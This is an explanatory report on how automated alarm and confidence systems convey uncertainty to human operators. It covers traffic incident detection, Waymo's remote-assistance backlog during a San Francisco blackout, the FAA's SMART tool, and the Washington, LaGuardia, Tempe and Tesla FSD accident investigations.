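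The researchers grouped the alarms and gave each group a confidence value, so that operators could concentrate on the groups with higher values during busy periods. A serious crash tends to set off several alarms as traffic backs up behind it, while a car on the shoulder may cause only one. The researchers therefore used a machine-learning method to find alarms that clustered in time and place as those from serious incidents do. They tried hundreds of settings and calculated confidence levels from sets of 159 and 766 settings, which suggests that a cluster received a higher confidence value when more settings identified it.

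Such a value measures how much versions of the same method agree, so 80% would not necessarily mean that four in five such clusters are serious. It also refers to the likely impact of an incident, not to whether a vehicle has stopped. An operator who reads a low value as "probably a false alarm" could dismiss a real breakdown.

Ranking alarms by clusters may also work least well on quiet roads, where Guin and colleagues argue automatic detection is still useful. A lorry stopped in a live lane at three in the morning has no queue behind it and might raise only one alarm. Unless the designers treat that case separately, the system could rank it near the bottom.

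The researchers applied the method to recorded alarms and reported that it could reduce them to a small number of high-confidence clusters. They did not measure how operators used the confidence values. They also couldn't tell how many incidents the cameras had missed, so the trial can't show whether an operator could safely assume that no alarm meant no incident. The road had little regular congestion, which makes false alarms less likely than on a busy urban motorway.

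The same project includes a rare field check of a different confidence score. The navigation app Waze assigns a confidence score to incidents that its users report, and Guin and colleagues compared these reports with the incident log kept by Georgia's traffic management system. Reports with higher scores were more likely to match an incident in the log, so the score was somewhat useful for telling reliable reports from unreliable ones. Whether the score was calibrated is harder to judge, because a report without a match could be false or a real incident that the log had missed. When an incident appeared in both sources, Waze users reported it before it was logged in 57% of cases, mostly by 5 to 15 minutes.

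### Robotaxis at dark traffic signals

Driverless cars can request help from a remote assistant when their confidence is low, which works as long as not too many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to congestion.

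In a later filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and cars waiting for an answer stayed at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 18 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If requests rise by about 40%, to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are blocking traffic while they wait, and the last of them will wait almost 14 minutes.

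Staffing for average demand works if cars mostly become uncertain for unrelated reasons, such as roadworks that affect one car but not another across town. A power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain about the same thing at once. Cars that stop can then block others, which creates more work. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at the university, some robotaxis were blocking others, and it may be hard to untangle them by assisting each car separately.

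In the affected area, the cars made 1,593 stops, almost two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that not all of these happened at dark signals and that some were due to ordinary traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, which fits the remaining 4%. SFCTA also reports "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

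SFCTA reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. San Francisco dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars.

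The rule for when an operator should check an alert also applies to a car that requests help. The check takes a few seconds if an assistant is free, but a long queue leaves the car blocking an intersection. In the earlier example, raising the loss from a check from 0.1 to 10 would raise the threshold for requesting help from 0.1% to about 10%. A car that requests help at the same level of uncertainty regardless of the queue will do so too often when assistants have the least time.

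Waymo has since made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as having a blackout, which reduces the number of requests. Marking a blackout can justifiably make a car more certain. Suppose its camera is 20 times as likely to see no light when a signal is dead as when it is working. If working signals normally outnumber dead ones 50 to 1 in such doubtful cases, the chance that a signal with no visible light is dead is only 29%. In a blackout area where half the signals are dead, the chance is 95%.

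Even when a car correctly detects that a signal is dead, it may not be safe to go. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where a car that applied the four-way-stop rule would be wrong. Fewer requests also give people fewer chances to notice such an error. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the number of requests or how often an assistant told a car to wait. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the requests were excessive or justified.

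### SMART and its "96% confidence level"

The FAA's newest planning tool has a published confidence figure but no explanation of it. On 21 September 2026 the agency launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* describes an $875 million system, built by Air Space Intelligence, that will start at three airports serving Washington. The system uses planned airline flights, weather and wind to adjust schedules and prevent congestion. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

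*We've got a real opportunity to do something transformational with AI* (2026), a report by the aviation news and analysis company CAPA, quotes FAA administrator Bryan Bedford as saying in May that three competing vendors were producing representations of how the airspace works "at about a 96% confidence level". Bedford was referring to the vendors' digital twins, which are computer models of the national airspace, and not to the chance that a particular schedule change is right.

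The figure could mean that 96% of simulated flights matched the real ones within some tolerance, such as five minutes. It could also be an average match between predicted and actual traffic in each sector, or a statistical confidence level, which describes the reliability of an estimation method. It may just have been an informal way of saying the models looked good. These meanings have very different implications for a planner. Under the first, 40 flights in every 1,000 fall outside the tolerance, and planners need to know whether those flights are scattered at random or concentrated on days with thunderstorms, when they most need the forecast.

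The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the union for the controllers who will work with SMART's results, told reporters that it had not helped design, test or implement the system and could not speak to its effect on controllers. SMART had been in service for just over two weeks by early October 2026, and no public data were available on how often planners accept, change or reject its proposals.

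## Accident investigations: uncertainty that was hidden or discounted

Few of the alerts in everyday records involve real danger. An accident investigation reconstructs a case that did, often second by second, from radar data, voice recordings and vehicle logs. It can show what the system had detected, what the operator saw and heard, and what the operator did next.

An accident report cannot show how often the same display worked. Suppose controllers receive 1,000 true warnings from an alert and act on 999 of them in time. Only the remaining warning leads to an accident report, and someone who read only that report would think the alert useless. Investigators also know how the events ended, which can make a warning sign look clearer than it was at the time.

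The four cases below are at different stages of investigation. The NTSB has published final reports on the Washington collision of 2025 and the Tempe crash of 2018, but its account of the LaGuardia collision of March 2026 is preliminary. That same month, the US road safety regulator moved its investigation of Tesla to a more detailed stage, but it had not yet found a defect.

### Washington: the same alert for every conflict

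On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026) reports that the controller's conflict alert first activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart on converging courses.

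The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains that this alert relies on three fixed-rule algorithms that check for conflicts independently. Some predict where the aircraft are going, and others consider only where they are now. Whichever algorithm finds a conflict, the controller hears the same tone and sees the same flashing "CA" beside both aircraft and an entry in a list. The controller has to work out how serious the conflict is from other information.

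Tower staff said they heard the alert often. Some alerts were for aircraft on diverging paths, and others continued after the controller had dealt with the problem. Radar replays of the last 18 minutes before the collision show five separate activations, or about 17 an hour. The West African system with so many false alerts produced about one a day. The five activations in Washington show how often the alert interrupted the controller, but the NTSB does not say how many were false.

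The controller, who was finishing an exchange with another helicopter, responded about six seconds after the alert began. He asked the army crew whether they had the airliner in sight, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter pilots pressed the microphone switch for 0.8 seconds during this instruction, so the crew did not hear the words "pass behind". The instructor pilot replied that he had the aircraft in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller approved.

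It is not clear that the controller had learned to ignore the alert, since he responded in six seconds. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events. The controller also recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so the alert may not have prompted him. His assistant heard the alert while she was writing down helicopter movements. The supervisor did not remember it, but he had been working for more than four hours, and the NTSB thought he was probably less alert by then.

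The content of the controller's response was a more serious problem. Under FAA rules, he should have given both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and, if possible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB concluded that this could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. It also noted that asking whether the crew could see the airliner took less mental effort than composing a safety alert, and the controller had 12 aircraft on his frequencies about 90 seconds before the collision. An automated alert that marked the conflict as severe might have led him to give an instruction instead of asking a question.

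Wilson (2026) called desensitisation "a concern" in her presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The NTSB supports this with the FAA team's estimate of nuisance alerts, but that estimate does not measure whether controllers respond more slowly after many such alerts. The radar study of five en route centres found no sign that they do. The concern is reasonable, but the Washington accident does not confirm it.

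The NTSB recommended that the FAA make conflict alerts more noticeable and meaningful according to the conflict's severity, and then train controllers to use the new version. An FAA manager told the inquiry that the software could already be improved to give a different colour or sound for each of the three algorithms.

A different signal for each algorithm would be only a rough form of graded alarm. An alert based on where the aircraft are now involves less guesswork than one based on a forecast, so a controller who knows which algorithm raised the alert knows something about how certain it is. But helicopters near this airport often passed close to airliners. FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 contain 4,067 encounters on two of the helicopter routes in which aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other, including 348 within 500 feet. A special sound for aircraft that were already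 close might therefore have become routine too. The NTSB expected severity cues to speed responses to the most critical alerts, but it did not report a test of such cues on traffic like this.

### Larger causes, and two other hidden uncertainties

The design of the conflict alert was a small part of the NTSB's explanation. The agency put first the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, its failure to review the route or act on warnings, and the heavy use of visual separation, in which a pilot agrees to see another aircraft and avoid it. The probable cause also included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airliner, the tower team's high workload and the army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the board approved 50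 recommendations and 74 findings, one of which concerned the controller's conflict alert.

Visual separation also hid uncertainty from the controller. About two minutes before the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot reported that he had the airliner in sight. It was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of several points of light in the same part of the sky. Homendy reports that the NTSB concluded he had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. An army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had found it, if he knew it was far away. The controller heard the same words whether a pilot had identified the aircraft or only expected to, and years of uneventful crossings gave him little reason to question them.

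The airliner's pilots received a different kind of incomplete warning. Their collision avoidance system can issue a traffic advisory, which tells pilots to look for another aircraft, or a stronger resolution advisory, which tells them to climb or descend. The pilots received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but the system suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent, partly to prevent nuisance alerts. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and many of those interviewed did not know the height below which resolution advisories were unavailable. A pilot who did not know this could have taken the absence of a resolution advisory to mean that the danger was not urgent.

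The alarm had graded levels, and the upper level was switched off at the height where the aircraft collided. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system with a lower cut-off height would have told the airliner's crew to manoeuvre and would have reduced the risk of a collision by more than 90%. The simulations recreated only this accident, so they do not show how many needless manoeuvres the lower cut-off would cause on ordinary landings. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether a lower height would be safe before requiring it.

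### LaGuardia: low confidence became silence

On 22 March 2026 an Air Canada Express airliner hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both pilots died and six other people were seriously injured. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events but does not yet assign a cause, and the 23 April version of its web page *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026) also calls its information preliminary.

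LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines radar with signals from transponders, which identify an aircraft or vehicle and help locate it. The system shows controllers a map of the airport and warns them if it predicts a conflict on a runway. That night, seven emergency vehicles without transponders had gathered near a taxiway. Radar detected them only intermittently, and their radar returns kept merging and separating. At the time of the accident, the display showed two targets instead of seven.

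The system gave no alert. At a briefing reported by AIN (2026), Homendy quoted the FAA's explanation that the merging vehicles had led to an "inability to create a track of high confidence". Without a reliable track of the truck's successive positions, the system could not compare the truck's movement with the airliner's, so it did not predict a conflict.

An example with invented numbers shows how a confidence threshold can have this effect. Suppose the software predicts a vehicle's path only after matching five radar updates in a row to that vehicle. If each update has a 95% chance of a clear match, a truck with no other vehicles nearby passes this test 77% of the time. If nearby vehicles reduce the chance to 50%, it passes only 3% of the time. The radar may still detect something at nearly every update, but the alerting software has no predicted path to check.

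At that point "no conflict predicted" can mean that the runway is clear or that the software cannot tell. The NTSB's account mentions no sign on the controllers' screens that conflict alerts might not work for the vehicles. A controller who knew that seven vehicles were waiting could have noticed that the map showed only two targets, but would also have had to know what this meant for the alerts.

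Double tracks over West Africa caused false alerts, which gives designers good reason to require a reliable track before issuing an alert. The LaGuardia system made the opposite error, showing several vehicles as fewer targets, and issued no alert. Lowering its threshold might have produced an alert for the fire truck, but could also have produced false alerts whenever vehicles stood close together near a runway.

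A less intrusive alternative would be to mark the part of the map where the system cannot form reliable tracks. Controllers would then know that the absence of an alert there is not evidence of safety, without being warned that a collision is likely. Transponders on the vehicles would remove more of the uncertainty, because the system could then identify each vehicle.

It is less clear that an alert would have prevented this collision. The controller cleared the truck to cross at 23:37:04, about 20 seconds before impact, and it began moving three seconds later. He told it to stop at about 23:37:12, so an alert triggered by the truck's movement could have come at most about five seconds earlier. Those seconds might still have mattered, because the airliner was 87 feet above the ground when the truck set off and its crew may have been able to abandon the landing.

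One of the truck's crew heard the first instruction to stop, "stop stop stop", on the tower frequency but did not know whom it was for. The truck kept accelerating. When he heard its call sign, he understood that the instruction was for them and noticed that they had already entered the runway. The controller was handling both the ground and tower frequencies while his colleague coordinated another emergency.

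The same surveillance system turned on red warning lights for the truck's crew at the runway entrance 33 seconds before the collision, and they stayed on until about three seconds before it. The system switches these lights on when an aircraft approaches to land, so they did not depend on a reliable track of the truck. The truck had the controller's permission to cross while the lights indicated that it should not. The preliminary report does not say whether the crew saw the lights or how they interpreted them.

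LaGuardia's system is also designed to switch the lights off two to three seconds before an aircraft reaches each intersection. During those seconds, unlit lights do not mean that the runway is safe to enter, so this is another case in which the absence of a warning is ambiguous. The lights went out as the truck reached the runway's edge, which was probably too late to affect its crew.

### Tempe: changing labels and a late alert

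At LaGuardia the vehicles' radar returns merged and separated. In the Tempe crash of 18 March 2018, Uber's software kept changing the label it gave the woman crossing the road. The table follows the sequence in the NTSB's 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
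| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted movement from an object's earlier positions and from the goals it assigned to each class of object. For example, the goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually to continue along it. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it could no longer use her earlier positions. If her classification then stayed the same briefly, it predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in. It never predicted that she would keep walking across the road.

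Software that kept the object's positions each time its label changed could have detected from those positions alone that it was crossing the road, without knowing whether it was a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves nearly 3 metres sideways in two seconds, which is most of the width of a traffic lane. The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

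At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, it had calculated that she was fully in the car's lane, which ruled out that plan, and it classified the situation as an emergency. This started a one-second delay that Uber used to guard against false alarms. The alert sounded only when the delay ended, as the car started a planned slowdown.

The delay probably made the impact worse, but without it the driver would still have had too little time to prevent the collision. The car was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact, travelling at about 43 mph. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 18 mph, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up force. Even an attentive driver alerted at that moment would have had almost no time to do more than begin to react.

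The earlier label changes came while a driver still had time to stop. At about 44 mph, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at the same rate needs to begin responding about 2.4 seconds before impact. A driver who takes 2.96 seconds to react, the average in the review of takeover studies, needs to begin about 4.4 seconds before impact. A warning at the first label change, 5.2 seconds before impact, would have been early enough for both.

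A warning each time the software changed an object's label might also have sounded too often to be useful. The accident report does not show how often the software relabelled signs, parked cars and people on the pavement during ordinary driving. Warning only when an object with an unstable label was close to the car's path might have worked better, but Uber would have needed its records of ordinary driving to count the false alerts.

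The test driver received no warning during the first 5.4 seconds after the system detected the woman, and was also not watching the road for most of that time. The NTSB found that the driver's phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and it named her failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety assessment, supervision of test drivers and lack of measures against the complacency that can develop when automation usually works.

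The driver was looking at her phone, so a confidence score on a screen would have done little to help, but a sound or vibration might have made her look up. The car had separate collision warning and emergency braking systems from its manufacturer, Volvo, but Uber disabled them while its own system was driving. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed.

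### Tesla: whether the system knew that it could not see

The Tempe car repeatedly detected the woman but misinterpreted what it detected. The concern with Tesla's driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is that it may miss a vehicle ahead and also fail to detect that its cameras' view has deteriorated. Despite its name, FSD requires the driver to supervise it and be ready to take over.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its investigation in October 2024. It moved the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Probes Tesla FSD Performance in Glare and Low Visibility* (2026). This stage usually comes before a recall, as Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* explains, but it is not a finding that the cars are defective. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4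 million in the first stage.

Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. As part of that change, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. NHTSA suspects that this software fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. It lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, and Just Auto reports that the agency was examining six more crashes for a possible connection.

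So far, the regulator says the software may not have detected or reported its impaired vision properly in these crashes. In many of them, according to Sriram and Shepardson, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver would then have had no warning about the hazard and no warning that the system might be unable to see one.

A system has difficulty judging from camera images alone whether its cameras are impaired. Thick fog or direct sun can remove the contrast that makes a vehicle visible, but a plain road under an even grey sky also has little contrast, so the software can mistake one for the other. A second kind of sensor can help. If radar detects a stationary object 60 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing, the mismatch is a reason to warn the driver, although radar can also produce false detections.

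Confidence scores for detected objects don't solve this problem, because a stopped car hidden by glare gets no score. A useful warning would have to be based on visibility, as the display in the fog simulator was.

Gizmodo reports that Tesla was developing an update to the visibility software the day after it reported a fatal 2023 crash to the regulator. Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had already had it. "Affected" could mean an earlier warning rather than an avoided crash.

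NHTSA plans to examine how widely Tesla has installed the update and whether it warns drivers in time. The crash count alone cannot show this. A proper test would also need drives in glare and fog that ended safely, to show how often the software gave a timely warning, and drives in clear weather, to show how often it warned unnecessarily. The crash count may also be too low, since Electrek reports that the agency is concerned Tesla may have under-reported related crashes.

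### What each operator could have known

The four cases differ in how much the system had registered and how much of that reached the operator.

| Case | What the system had registered | What the operator saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | A conflict between two aircraft | The usual alert, 26 seconds before impact, with no indication of severity |
| LaGuardia | Unstable radar returns from a group of vehicles | Two targets on the map and no alert |
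| Tempe | An object whose label kept changing | No warning until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Tesla crashes under investigation | Possibly neither the hazard nor the poor visibility | Possibly no warning, or one too late to help |

In the Washington, LaGuardia and Tempe cases, the system had information that its designers could have shown to the operator. The conflict alert software in Washington had separate results from three algorithms, LaGuardia's system could not form reliable tracks, and Uber's software in Tempe had changed its classification of the woman several times. If NHTSA's concern about Tesla is correct, a better display would not be enough, because the software would first have to detect that its visibility was lost.

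More information would have helped some operators more than others. The Washington controller had about 20 seconds left when he spoke to the helicopter, enough time to tell it to turn or climb. The LaGuardia controller recognised the danger himself within about eight seconds of clearing the truck, but then had trouble getting its crew to stop. The Tempe driver needed something to make her look up several seconds earlier.

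False alarms influenced several of these designs. The Washington conflict alert sounded often, for conflicts of every severity, while the airliner's system suppressed its strongest warning at low altitude. Uber delayed its car's response by one second. The accidents show the harm these choices could do when the danger was real, but finding out how many needless manoeuvres and interruptions the suppressed warnings would have caused requires records of flights and drives that ended safely.
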